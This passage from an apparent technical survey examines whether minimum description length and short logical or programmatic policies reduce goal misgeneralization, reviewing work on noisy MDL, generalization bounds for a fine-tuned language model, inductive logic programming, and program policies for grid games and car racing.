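The guarantees so far apply to programs that fit clean data perfectly. Real feedback contains mistakes, so the shortest program that fits it may not be the best one, even when the training and test distributions are the same. In *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, Manoj and Srebro (2023) study a learner that returns the shortest program that fits every label, including the wrong ones.

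In their main case, a program gives the right yes-or-no answer to every input, and random noise then flips a fraction $\eta$ of the answers. They prove that, as the data grow, the error of the shortest fitting program tends to

$$2\eta(1-\eta).$$

With 10% noise that is 18%, measured on new data with the same noise. The underlying rule would get only 10% wrong.

The reason is that the shortest program that fits the noise does badly on new inputs. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples have flipped answers. A program that combined the good rule with a list of exceptions would do almost as well as the good rule alone, since the listed inputs would rarely come up again. But if each exception takes 30 bits to identify, the list takes 30,000 bits.

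A much shorter program adds a pseudo-random function that flips one answer in ten, picked so that on the training inputs it flips exactly the right ones. Specifying that function takes about $10{,}000 \times H(0.1) \approx 4{,}690$ bits, where

$$H(\eta) = -\eta\log_2\eta - (1-\eta)\log_2(1-\eta).$$

On new inputs, the function still flips one answer in ten at random, including correct ones. The preference for brevity leads to this kind of program rather than the list.

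For noise that follows some pattern, Manoj and Srebro prove a weaker upper limit of $1 - 2^{-H(\eta)}$, about 28% when the best program errs 10% of the time. They leave open whether the shortest program ever does that badly. Their proof rests on a guarantee that uses only length. If a learner fits all $n$ examples with programs that average $L$ bits, its average true error $E$ satisfies

$$-\log_2(1-E) \le \frac{L}{n}.$$

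They also show that length alone can't support anything stronger. Suppose the right answer is always "no", and a perverse learner looks for a random function that answers "yes" with probability $\alpha$ but happens to answer "no" on every training example. Specifying such a function takes about $n\log_2\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$ bits. The guarantee then allows an error of $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is how often the function errs. At one bit per example, the learner could be tossing coins on new inputs. (MDL itself would return the far shorter program that always answers "no". The example is about what follows from a program's length, whatever method produced it.)

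The usual cure for fitting noise is to accept some training errors and give length more weight. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, work out how much weight is right. Their learner minimizes

$$\lambda L + \log_2\binom{n}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of training errors and the second term is the cost of recording where they occurred. Ordinary MDL has $\lambda = 1$. With that setting the error can stay above that of the best program however much data arrives. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, mention the same weakness in cases where every available model is wrong but some are useful. If $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero, a badly chosen language can push the error arbitrarily close to 100%. If it grows like $\sqrt n$, the learner eventually does as well as the best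 program. But once $\lambda$ exceeds about $10n$, length can outweigh any amount of evidence, and the error can approach 50%.

In the coin room, putting too much weight $\lambda$ on program length leads the learner to select the proxy again. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 levels have a randomly placed coin. Recording the proxy's roughly 182 failures takes about 1,300 bits, so ordinary MDL easily selects the intended program, which is only 20 bits longer. But weighting length by $\lambda$ makes the penalty for those 20 bits $20\lambda$, so the learner selects the proxy when $\lambda$ is above 65. The rule of thumb $\lambda = \sqrt n$ exceeds that threshold, giving 100. Zhu and Srebro's more careful formula, which accounts for the length of the intended program, gives about 14, which is low enough. With ten times as many levels, $\sqrt n$ would also be low enough.

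### A bound for a language model

These bounds are normally useless for a large neural network, because its billions of weights take billions of bits to write down, which pushes the margin far above 100%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first useful bounds for billion-parameter language models trained with rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

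Their proof follows the three steps above, but they count only the bits needed to describe how training changed the model. The pretrained model is treated as part of the language and costs nothing. To make the change small, they proceeded in three stages:

1. They trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning, with a large number of adjustable weights.
2. They trained a "student" to match the teacher on answers that the student itself produced. The student had only 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all.
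3. They rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the list.

The result was 3,426 bits long for programming, 7,726 for mathematics and 7,987 for database queries. With 456,285 mathematics problems and $\delta = 0.05$, the simple formula from earlier gives a margin of 7.7 points. Because there were over 2.5 million database tasks, their margin is only 3.3 points. The full theorem adds allowances for randomness in the model's answers and for scoring a sample of 4,096 tasks. The final guarantees were 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy.

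The bound depends only on the length of the final description, so using the large teacher added no bits. Without the teacher, the guarantees were 15% lower on average. The researchers also tried ten degrees of rounding, kept the best, and added 4 bits to the description to account for that choice. Designers who tried ten vocabularies in the coin room and kept the one with the best bound would also have to add 4 bits.

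A list of 3,984 rounded numbers is short enough for a useful guarantee, but nobody could tell from reading it what goal the model is pursuing. The list is short only in a language that already contains the whole pretrained model, much as `go_to coin` was short because the language already included `go_to`.

Zhu and colleagues state that their guarantees fail if the kind of task changes, unless someone has tasks of the new kind to score the model on. With such tasks, the length term disappears, because the student is already fixed and Hoeffding's inequality can be applied to that one program without dividing $\delta$ among many. They tested each student on the other three subjects and got informative guarantees for all twelve combinations, nine of them above the original model's accuracy. Training on mathematics transferred best, with a guarantee on general knowledge 25.9 points above the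 original model's accuracy. The student trained on database queries had a guarantee on mathematics 4.0 points below the original model's accuracy.

The same test works in the coin room if we keep 1,000 moved-coin levels out of the search and then run the chosen program on them. The margin is $\sqrt{3.00/2{,}000}$, or 3.9 points, regardless of the program's length. The proxy would fail in about 91% of these levels despite its short description.

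### Ruling out memorization

The best argument for description-length bounds is that they rule out memorization, one way a program can fail on new levels. Suppose the training set has 10,000 different mazes, and a program solves them by storing something about each. At one bit per maze, the program needs 10,000 bits, and the bound's margin is 59 points. At four bits per maze, the margin is over 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. A 40-bit program that solves all 10,000 mazes is too short to store something about each, so it must be using something they have in common.

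In goal misgeneralization, though, the agent has usually learned something the training levels share, such as the coin being at the far right in CoinRun.

Short programs have an advantage when designers can supply some distinguishing levels but not many. The 40-bit program needed 200 moved-coin levels to guarantee a failure rate of at most 15% on such levels. A 7,726-bit policy, the length of the mathematics student's description, would need about 35,000. In practice a longer policy may need far fewer, because policies often perform better than their guarantees, as the robot among the cylinders did.

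## Inductive logic programming and agents that act by logical rules

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning that searches for explicit logical rules, and many recent ILP systems return the shortest rules that fit the examples. ILP researchers have also tested learning with and without this preference for brevity while keeping the vocabulary and examples the same. Hardly anyone has run this kind of experiment on agents.

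### Learning a rule from examples

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, introduce the field with four people. Alice and Bob build Lego for a living, while Claire and Dave are estate agents. Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. Only Alice is happy. An ILP system receives `happy(alice)` as a positive example, the same statement about the other three as negative examples, and the facts about jobs and hobbies as background knowledge. It then looks for a rule that covers the positive examples and none of the negative ones:

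```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so the rule means that anyone who builds Lego and enjoys it is happy. The rule has three literals, one before the sign and two after it. ILP systems usually treat any fact they can't derive as false, so the user doesn't have to state that Bob doesn't enjoy Lego.

The people who set up the task also decide which predicates (properties and relations) a rule may use, and often how many variables it may contain. ILP researchers call these restrictions the language bias. They limit which rules can be learned, just as a domain-specific language limits which programs can be learned as a policy.

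Several rules usually fit, so the system needs a way to rank them. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) states the standard cost as a pair,

$$\text{cost}(h) = (\text{errors}(h),\ \text{literals}(h)),$$

and compares the second number only when the first is equal. The rule `happy(A) :- enjoys_lego(A)` has just two literals, but it gets Claire wrong, so it loses. If nobody had asked Claire, it would have made no errors and the system would have preferred it. One negative example made the difference.

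*An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026) describes how the ILP system Popper finds a rule set with the lowest cost by starting with the smallest candidates and working up. Popper generates a candidate, tests it on the examples and looks for the smallest combination of promising candidates that covers every positive example. It then uses each failure to narrow the search. If a rule covers no positive example, adding conditions can't help, so Popper discards all longer versions of the rule without testing them.

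### The coin room as an ILP task

The programs in the coin room were policies, but ILP can also learn the goal itself, as a rule for which situations count as success. Suppose we record the agent's walk along the bottom row of a training level. The last square, where the coin lies, is a positive example, and the nine squares before it are negative ones. The vocabulary has two predicates, which gives two obvious candidates:

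```
reached(A) :- at_coin(A).
reached(A) :- at_right_wall(A).
```

Both programs have two literals and make no errors, so they score equally. Once Popper has found one of them, it searches only for smaller programs and never tests the other. The search order therefore determines which goal it learns.

Suppose the agent moves one square up from the coin and that square is recorded as a negative example. The agent is still at the right wall but no longer at the coin, so the wall rule misclassifies the example and the learner chooses the coin rule. This doesn't require a new level, because nine of the ten squares along the right wall would work and every training room already contains them. When the search scores whole runs of a policy instead, those squares provide no information, because the wall-seeking program never visits them. Learning the goal from labeled situations therefore has an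 advantage here, provided somebody labels them.

The advantage does not extend to the rule `reached(A) :- at_corner(A)`, where `at_corner` is true only in the bottom right square. This rule gives the right answer in every square of every training room, so only a level with the coin moved can rule it out.

The choice of predicates can also turn this tie into a certain failure. If the designers supply `at_corner` but leave out `at_coin`, the intended rule has to compare two positions:

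```
reached(A) :- agent_square(A,S), coin_square(A,S).
```

It has three literals, while the corner rule has two. If no level distinguishes the two rules, a solver that minimizes errors and then length will now always return the corner rule.

### Trading errors against literals

Putting errors first works badly when some labels are wrong, because the solver will add any number of literals to fit one mistaken example. Many ILP systems therefore use a version of minimum description length:

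$$\text{MDL}(h) = \text{size}(h) + \text{fp}(h) + \text{fn}(h).$$

Here size is the number of literals in the rules, fp is the number of negative examples they cover, and fn is the number of positive examples they miss. This measure is cruder than counting bits because it gives one literal the same weight as one error.

In the coin room without `at_coin`, counting one error the same as one unit of program size leaves the two rules tied after one counterexample. The corner rule has a cost of 2 + 1 = 3, and the intended rule has a cost of 3 + 0 = 3. A second counterexample is needed before the intended rule has the lower cost, whereas one is enough under the errors-first cost. *HyDI* (2026), which combines deep learning with Popper, gives the two kinds of error adjustable weights. If a wrongly covered example counted double, one counterexample would again be enough.

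The MDL score also lets a solver skip candidates. Suppose a two-literal rule misses three positive examples. Generalizing it can recover at most those three, so a more general hypothesis with over five literals cannot score better. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) proves this and a matching result for more specific hypotheses.

With few examples, though, MDL may learn nothing. On a dataset about a university computer science department, the errors-first cost led to a five-literal hypothesis that covered five positive examples and two negative ones. Hocquette and Cropper explain that MDL rejects this hypothesis because it removes five errors but adds two, and its five literals bring the total cost above that of having no rule.

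### Learning from successes alone

Designers may have recordings of successes and nothing else. The shortest error-free rule is then "every situation is a success", which both the errors-first cost and MDL would select. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, propose a score that avoids this. Minimum message length (MML) imagines sending the examples $E$ to someone in two parts, first the hypothesis $h$ and then the examples, encoded with its help:

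$$C(h,E) = -\log_2 P(h) - \log_2 P(E \mid h).$$

This is closely related to the MDL principle, but it differs from the simple score above in how each part is calculated. Naming a predicate that is true of many things takes fewer bits than naming a rare one. The second part includes the bits needed to pick out the observed examples from all the situations the rule covers. If a rule covers $m$ situations and $k$ of them are among the examples, that takes $\log_2\binom{m}{k}$ bits. Very general rules take few bits to state, but picking out the examples then takes many.

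We can apply this to the coin room with one recorded success per level and no negative examples. In each level, `at_coin` is true in 1 square and `at_right_wall` in 10. `at_coin` therefore makes up 1/11 of the background facts and takes 3.46 bits to name, while `at_right_wall` makes up 10/11 and takes 0.14 bits. The remaining terms are the same for both rules, so they don't affect the comparison.

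- With one level, the coin rule covers a single square and picking it costs nothing. Picking one of ten wall squares costs 3.32 bits. Both totals are 3.46 bits, an exact tie.
- With two levels, the coin rule still costs 3.46 bits. The wall rule has to pick 2 squares out of 20, which takes $\log_2 190 \approx 7.57$ bits, for a total of 7.71.

So from the second level on, MML selects the coin rule using only recorded successes. If touching the wall anywhere counted as success, it would be a strange coincidence for every recorded success to be at the coin. But `at_corner` covers exactly the same squares as `at_coin`, so it has the same message length. MML can reject a proxy that is too broad for the evidence, but not one that coincides with the intended goal in every situation the designers included.

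To compare MML with MDL, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 random programs for each task and took the best one under each score. They found no significant difference between the two methods on 30 standard tasks, or when they gave 10% to 50% of the training examples random labels. They also varied the proportion of positive examples in training sets of 20 and 50. MML had higher average accuracy in all 12 of these conditions, significantly so in 11. MML's largest advantage was 6.8 percentage points, with a single training example.

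ILP doesn't normally use random sampling, so they repeated the one-class test with a proper search and an approximate version of the score. MML beat MDL by 9.2 points with only positive examples and by 25.9 points with only negative ones. With only negative examples, MDL gives the empty program a perfect score because it has no literals and makes no errors. Their search isn't guaranteed to find the best program, unlike that of the MDL system they compared against. The gains come from better accounting for the evidence the examples provide about a rule's scope, and a heavier penalty on length wouldn't have produced them.

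### Do smaller hypotheses generalize better?

Hocquette and Cropper borrow Pedro Domingos's distinction between two versions of Occam's razor. The first is that if two hypotheses do equally well on new data, we should prefer the simpler one because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is that if two hypotheses do equally well on the training data, the simpler one will probably do better on new data. Hocquette and Cropper describe the first as widely accepted and the second as "generally incorrect", but a remedy for goal misgeneralization needs something like the second. The first gives a reason to hope that somebody can read the program, which is a separate benefit.

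The earlier evidence they review on this prediction is mixed. Esmeir and Markovitch found support for it in decision trees, but Murphy and Pazzani found that, among decision trees consistent with the training data, slightly larger ones often outperformed the smallest. Zahálka and Železný argued that overfitting depends on how many hypotheses a learner tries, not on how complex they are. This agrees with the reasoning behind description-length bounds, where length serves only to divide the risk among many candidates.

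Hocquette and Cropper's study is the most useful evidence here. They ran Popper with seven cost functions on over 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, including drug design, image puzzles and strategies for grid games. They set no time limit, so every hypothesis Popper returned was optimal for its cost function. Two of the functions, Error and ErrorSize, minimize training errors, but ErrorSize then also minimizes the number of literals, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of brevity.

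The preference for small programs made little difference overall. Average accuracy on test examples was 88% without it and 87% with it, and the correlation between the two sets of results rounded to 1.00. Minimizing size lowered accuracy by 4% on the Alzheimer's drug tasks. It raised accuracy by 1% on Zendo, a game of guessing a secret rule, and by 2% on string transformations, where recursion lets a short program handle inputs of any length.

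ErrorSize nevertheless ranked first (counting ties) in 15 of the 25 domains, compared with 7 for Error. Since its average was no higher, it seems to have beaten Error by small margins in many domains and lost by larger ones in a few.

Minimizing size had a statistically significant effect on synthetic data but not on real-world data. The researchers' explanation is that people tend to build synthetic tasks around a simple rule, so a preference for simple rules works well on those tasks. Real-world tasks, such as those involving Alzheimer's drugs, may not have a simple underlying rule. Minimizing size also helped when there were fewer than ten positive examples, which is when many hypotheses fit the data and the learner has to choose among them.

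MDL, by contrast, was the worst of the functions with fewer than ten positive examples and the best with more than a hundred. It learned nothing on a satellite diagnosis task with nine positive examples.

None of this measures what happens when a proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior. Unless a dataset came with its own test set, the researchers split it at random, so most test examples resembled the training examples. The coin rule and the corner rule would both have scored 100% on such a test. The researchers also used only one language bias per task and left the effect of changing it to future work. Still, if brevity doesn't reliably lower error even on familiar kinds of examples, it would be surprising if it reliably did so on unfamiliar ones.

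### GALOIS: rules inside a hand-written program

An agent can use logical rules as its policy. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, trained such agents on a few demonstrations of each of six grid games. Their explicit prior over programs comes from a probabilistic grammar, in which each further choice generally makes a program less likely. The resulting policies generalized to quite different versions of the games, and the method needed 20 to 1,000 times less data than training convolutional networks. But the comparison changes the vocabulary and the form of the policy along with the prior, so we can't credit the prior alone for the improvement.

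Cao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GALOIS*, let us separate these factors a little better. GALOIS starts from a sketch, a program that people write with some parts left blank. The sketch is a loop with three blanks, which the researchers call WHERE, HOW and WHAT. In each round,

1. WHERE chooses a subgoal, such as the key or the door;
2. HOW chooses a direction, again and again, until the agent gets there;
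3. WHAT chooses an action, such as picking up the key.

Each blank has a set of candidate rules with adjustable weights. The agent plays, and training shifts weight toward the rules that bring more reward. The objective includes an extra term that encourages exploration, but no term that penalizes length.

The researchers used four tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal square. In BoxKey, the key is inside a box. In UnlockPickup, the agent has to drop the key after opening the door and then pick up an object. MultiRoom has a series of colored doors whose order changes between episodes.

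The researchers trained on small grids (8 by 8, or 6 by 6 for UnlockPickup) and tested on larger ones. They used several standard methods to train the neural policies, including proximal policy optimization (PPO). They trained each neural policy twice, once on ordinary observations and once on the list of logical facts that GALOIS receives. The table gives average returns on the largest grids. Its last column shows how much of the gap between ordinary PPO and GALOIS disappeared when PPO received the logical facts.

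| Task | Largest grid | PPO, ordinary inputs | PPO, logical inputs | GALOIS | Gap closed by inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 20×20 | 0.211 | 0.768 | 0.966 | 74% |
| BoxKey | 20×20 | 0.124 | 0.874 | 0.987 | 87% |
| UnlockPickup | 18×18 | 0.032 | 0.899 | 0.977 | 92% |
| MultiRoom | 20×20 | 0.001 | 0.078 | 0.519 | 15% |

In the first three tasks, most of the apparent advantage of logical rules came from the inputs, as Rajabpour and colleagues suspected of such comparisons in general. In MultiRoom, GALOIS still outscored PPO with logical inputs when the grid size changed, but most of that gap was already present on the training grid, where GALOIS scored 0.663 and PPO scored 0.236. The gap therefore mostly reflects how well the agents learned the original task.

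### When the key is outside the box

Larger grids change the distances but not the task. Cao and colleagues also changed the task, with a version of BoxKey in which the key lies in the open and the agent no longer needs the box. GALOIS scored 0.976 in this version, compared with 0.975 in training, while PPO fell from 0.714 to 0.126. PPO's training score matches that of the PPO version with logical inputs, so the inputs don't explain this gap.

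GALOIS succeeds because of a readable rule that sends the agent to the box if it holds no key and no key is in view. When the key is in the open, this rule doesn't apply, and another rule sends the agent straight to the key.

It would be easy to credit brevity for this, but the shortest plan in the experiment was the one that failed. Another method, MPPS, followed a fixed sequence:

```
toggle_box(); get_key(); open_door(); reach_goal()
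```

That is four calls. The part of the GALOIS program that chooses subgoals has four rules of five literals each. Both plans work in the training levels, where MPPS scored 0.949, so a preference for short plans would have favored the fixed sequence. With the key outside the box, MPPS scored 0.119. (The count leaves out the learned routines behind each call, which may be long.)

GALOIS also did not find the right condition by choosing among equally good ones. During training, the agent holds no key both before and after it opens the box, but it has to act differently at those two moments. With the predicates it had, checking for a visible key was a natural way to tell them apart. Suppose the vocabulary had also included a test for whether the box is closed. The rule "go to the box if you hold no key and the box is closed" has the same number of literals and fits training just as well, so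 the designers would face the same kind of tie as between the coin and the wall. That rule would still send the agent to the box when the key is in full view.

Some of the failures in this test were failures of capability rather than of goals. An agent that opened the box unnecessarily and then finished the task would lose only a little, 0.01 for each extra action. MPPS lost 0.83, equivalent to about 83 wasted actions, so many of its runs probably never finished the task.

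The hierarchical neural method h-DQN, which had the same hand-written subgoals as GALOIS, did surprisingly well. Its score fell only from 0.541 to 0.476, though it had never learned the task very well. On an altered UnlockPickup, with the door already open and no key, its score fell further, from 0.824 to 0.434, while PPO dropped to 0.098 and GALOIS scored 0.983. So the hand-written subgoals seem to explain part of the robustness, and rules with explicit conditions explain some of the rest.

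A program learned without a length penalty can be repetitive. The MultiRoom program, for example, has three nearly identical rules, for yellow, blue and red doors. If the vocabulary had a single subgoal for any door, one rule could replace all three and would also handle a green door. A preference for shorter programs might have helped here, but only after someone had added that subgoal to the vocabulary.

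### NUDGE: rules copied from a neural agent

In *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) learn rules without a sketch, using a neural policy as a guide. Their system, NUDGE, requires a neural agent that already plays the game well. It builds candidate rules by adding conditions one at a time to simple rules. A candidate scores highly if it recommends the same actions as the neural agent, and the best go on to the next round. NUDGE then learns a weight for each rule from the game's reward.

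Scoring a candidate involves dividing by how often its conditions hold. Rules with few conditions hold often, so this lowers their scores. The researchers added the division to stop simple rules from scoring too well, which is close to the opposite of a simplicity prior. They also fix the number of rules in the final policy in advance.

NUDGE was tested on three games and then, without retraining, on changed versions of them. In GetOut, the agent fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding an enemy, and the changed version has a larger world with five enemies. In 3Fishes, it eats a smaller fish and dodges a bigger one, but in the changed version color replaces size as the sign of danger. In Loot, it collects keys and opens the matching chests, which have different colors in the changed version.

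| Changed game | Random play | Neural PPO | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut, five enemies | −22.5 | −20.88 | 3.60 |
| 3Fishes, color for size | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |
| Loot, new colors | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |

The neural policies barely outperformed random play. All the agents received object descriptions instead of pixels, so this isn't a comparison between pixels and symbols. But NUDGE also had relations such as `closeby` and `on_left`, which the neural policies would have had to work out from coordinates.

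Before the 3Fishes test, the researchers replaced the predicate for "is bigger" with one for "has the same color" in NUDGE's rules. The agent didn't adapt on its own, so the result isn't evidence of generalization. It does show how easily a person can correct a readable policy once they know the new goal, which is useful because nobody can correct a neural network by swapping one word.

Loot is the best case for rule learning. Its vocabulary included a predicate for color, but the learned rules printed in the paper don't use it. Changing the colors therefore couldn't mislead the agent, and its score stayed close to the original 5.66. The search must have left color out, perhaps because it adds conditions one at a time and stops after a limited number of rounds, which roughly limits the length of the rules. Delfosse and colleagues didn't vary the number of rounds, so this explanation is a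 guess.

A version of NUDGE that accepted every generated rule, instead of following the neural agent's guidance, played worse than NUDGE. It had 30 rules in 3Fishes and 40 in Loot, while the smallest NUDGE policies had 6 and 8. But NUDGE also did better in GetOut, where both versions had 5 rules, which suggests that choosing good rules mattered more than having few.

The neural guidance can also pass on a misgeneralized goal. If the neural agent has learned to run to the right instead of to the coin, candidate rules for running right will score well. Later training on reward won't correct them unless it includes levels where running right doesn't lead to the coin.

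### What a person can read off the rules

A short list of rules may not describe an agent's behavior completely. When Delfosse and colleagues set all the weights on NUDGE's rules to 1, the score in Loot fell from 5.66 to 0.51, slightly below random play. The rules had not changed, so much of the agent's performance depended on the weights. The description length of such a policy would therefore have to include them.

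Readers who rely on the names of rules can also be misled. The researchers labeled the rules to make their purpose clear, and one rule for 3Fishes is labeled `up_to_eat`. Its conditions require the other fish to be bigger than the agent, so it recommends moving up to eat when the agent should dodge.

GALOIS better shows how reading a program can help. When Cao and colleagues reused the BoxKey program for UnlockPickup, it included a rule to open any box the agent reaches. In UnlockPickup the object to pick up is itself a box, and opening it makes it disappear, so the agent can never finish the task. Further training can remove the rule, but a person can also find it by reading the program and delete it before that training.

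ILP can also produce readable rules without replacing the neural agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses ILP to find rules that approximate what trained agents do and measures, among other things, how well the rules match the agents' behavior. Finding such rules doesn't change the agent's goal, though it might reveal a proxy to someone who then retrains the agent. Here too, people supply the predicates. If an agent heads for the corner and nobody supplied `at_corner`, the rules can't include it, and the solver may well describe the agent as going to the coin.

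## Program policies for racing, grid tasks and parking

Researchers who search for program policies commonly report that the programs generalize better than neural policies. In 2025, Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined four papers that reported this for car racing, the Karel grid world and parking. In racing and Karel, neural policies often generalized too after the team changed how it trained them. How much of the programs' advantage remains, and whether brevity contributes to it, depends on how each search works.

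### Imitating a neural driver

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) tests Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS) in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. NDPS looks for a short program that drives like a neural network. The program reads 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration.

People first write a sketch, as they do for GALOIS. The racing sketch allows `if` statements that switch between PID controllers, a standard tool of control engineering. A PID controller keeps a sensor reading $h$ near a target $\epsilon$ by setting the action to

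$$c_1(\epsilon - h_t) + c_2\sum_{i=t-4}^{t}(\epsilon - h_i) + c_3(h_{t-1}-h_t).$$

It therefore responds to the current error, the total error over the last five readings and the latest change in the reading. The search has to find the conditions and constants:

1. Train a neural driver by reinforcement learning and record a lap.
2. Generate program templates that the sketch allows, tune their constants to match the neural driver's recorded actions, race the closest matches and keep the one with the highest reward.
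3. Race the current program, and record what the neural driver would have done in each situation the program got into.
4. Generate templates similar to the current program, giving priority to shorter ones. Tune them and keep the program closest to the neural driver over all recorded situations.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops rising.

Step 3 matters because a program that drifts slightly off the neural driver's line reaches situations the neural driver never encountered. Without this step, twelve hours of search found no program that could finish a lap on either training track. Leaving out the sketch had the same result.

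One acceleration program that NDPS found amounts to this:

```
if abs(track_position) < 0.001
then keep engine speed near 0.44
else keep engine speed near 0.40
```

Verma and colleagues trained neural networks and programs to drive on two tracks, then tested each driver on two others. The networks were faster in training (54 seconds a lap against the programs' 62 on the easier track) but crashed in all four tests on unseen tracks, while the programs finished all four. The programs also steered more smoothly. The acceleration program uses two of the 29 sensors. When those two failed half the time, the program still drove 1,976 meters on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove 21.

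Apart from the order of the templates, NDPS favors brevity only when two programs' lap times are within a second of each other, in which case it returns the one with fewer `if` statements. On the easier track, a version of the search that allowed no `if` statements produced a program only 0.04 seconds slower. But Verma and colleagues tested only the full version on the unseen tracks, so they did not compare how the shorter and longer programs generalize.

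The program learned by copying a network that crashed on every new track, but the program didn't crash on those tracks. This suggests that a restricted language can keep a program from copying some of its teacher's faulty behavior. But it can only exclude behavior that the language can't express, and most languages can easily express "always go right".

A follow-up paper, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019), lets the program influence the network as well. Its method, PROPEL, starts from a simple hand-written controller, adds a neural correction to the controller's actions, and trains the correction on reward. It then searches for a new program that imitates the controller and correction combined, and repeats the process several times.

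Programs and neural drivers were trained on each of five tracks and tested on the other four, using 25 random seeds. At least half the programs finished in 10 of the 20 pairings of training and test track, compared with 2 of 20 for neural drivers. But most of the neural drivers had never mastered two of the five tracks in training, where 68% and 92% of them crashed. Excluding the eight pairings with those training tracks, the counts are 5 of 12 for programs and 2 of 12 for neural drivers. The programs still did better, but they mostly crashed in the other seven pairings, and the neural drivers were faster in both pairings where they finished.

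### Searching a map of Karel programs

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEAPS, which needs neither a sketch nor a neural teacher. Before it is given any task, LEAPS learns to represent Karel programs as vectors, or lists of numbers. It trains two networks on 50,000 random programs, with an average length of about 18 tokens and a maximum of 44. One network turns a program into a vector, and the other turns the vector back into a program.

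Training required the decoded program to match the original's tokens and behavior, and a third network to predict the program's actions from its vector. Programs that behave alike therefore tend to have vectors that are close together, even if their code differs, as with `repeat 2: move` and `move move`.

Given a task, LEAPS samples a batch of vectors, decodes them into programs, runs the programs and uses their rewards to decide where to sample next. Nothing in this search penalizes length, but training on random programs has a similar effect, because LEAPS has trouble finding programs more complex than the ones it was trained on. This hurt its performance on Harvester, where the agent has to pick up a marker from every square. The researchers' own solution is longer and more complex than most of the random programs. LEAPS scored 0.45, and a neural policy that received the whole grid scored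 0.90.

Trivedi and colleagues tested how well policies learned on small grids, 12×12 for StairClimber and 8×8 for Maze, generalized to 100×100 grids. LEAPS scored 1.00 on both tasks, while no neural policy scored above 0.04.

Some of those low scores are not clear evidence of poor generalization. The network that received the whole grid couldn't accept a larger one, so the researchers retrained it from scratch at the new size. Its score of zero therefore shows a failure to learn the large task and doesn't measure generalization. A recurrent network, which has a memory, received the same perceptions as the programs, but it had scored only 0.13 on StairClimber even at the original size. Its drop in Maze, from 1.00 to 0.04, is the one clear failure to generalize among the neural policies.

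### A loop for leaving a parking space

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, studied a car that has to get out from between two parked cars without touching either. Their policies are state machines, which have a few modes, each with its own action, and conditions for switching between them. One that they learned works like this:

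```
mode 1: forward and left
        to mode 2 when the front gap is 0.31 or less
        to mode 3 when the car is far enough out
mode 2: back and right
        to mode 1 when the rear gap is 0.33 or less
mode 3: forward and right
        stop when the car is parallel to the lane
```

In a tighter space, the car repeats modes 1 and 2 more times. The program doesn't fix the number of repetitions, so the researchers expected it to generalize.

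A teacher and a student alternate to learn such a state machine. For several starting positions, the teacher uses a model of the car's motion to compute a good loop-free sequence of actions, each with a fixed duration. The student then looks for the state machine most likely to have produced those sequences. In the next round, the teacher again looks for high-reward sequences, but now favors ones the current state machine could plausibly produce.

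Four modes were enough for all six control tasks in Inala and colleagues' paper. They point out that the number of possible transition structures grows exponentially with the number of modes, so finding the right structure when there are many modes could take an exponential amount of data. Description-length bounds rest on similar reasoning.

Each method was trained five times, and the reported results are for the policy that did best in training. The state machines passed every test run in four of the six tasks, including parking. The neural policies mostly did well in training and poorly in the tests, although they generalized in two tasks.

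The researchers then widened the range of parking spaces used in training until it covered the test range, but this more varied data was not enough for the neural policy to do well in the test spaces. Its test results improved at first, then declined because it no longer mastered the training spaces.

### Racing again, with a more cautious reward

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the racing programs generalized because they drove more slowly. They tested this by keeping the neural driver and changing its reward. For a car moving forward at speed $V$, at an angle $\theta$ to the track and a distance $d$ from its center line, the reward at each step is

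$$V\,(\beta\cos\theta - |\sin\theta| - |d|).$$

The original experiments used $\beta = 1$, and the cautious version uses $\beta = 0.5$. Driving faster raises the reward when the expression in brackets is positive and lowers it when the expression is negative. For a car on the center line, the expression stays positive up to an angle of 45 degrees with the original reward but only about 27 degrees with the cautious one. For a car pointing straight along the track, the distance from the center within which driving faster raises the reward falls by half.

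Lap times are in minutes and seconds. The last column gives the number of cautious neural drivers that completed each track. Only drivers that had mastered a training track were tested on the unseen tracks listed below it.

| Track | NDPS program | Neural, original reward | Neural, cautious reward | Cautious drivers finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
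| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
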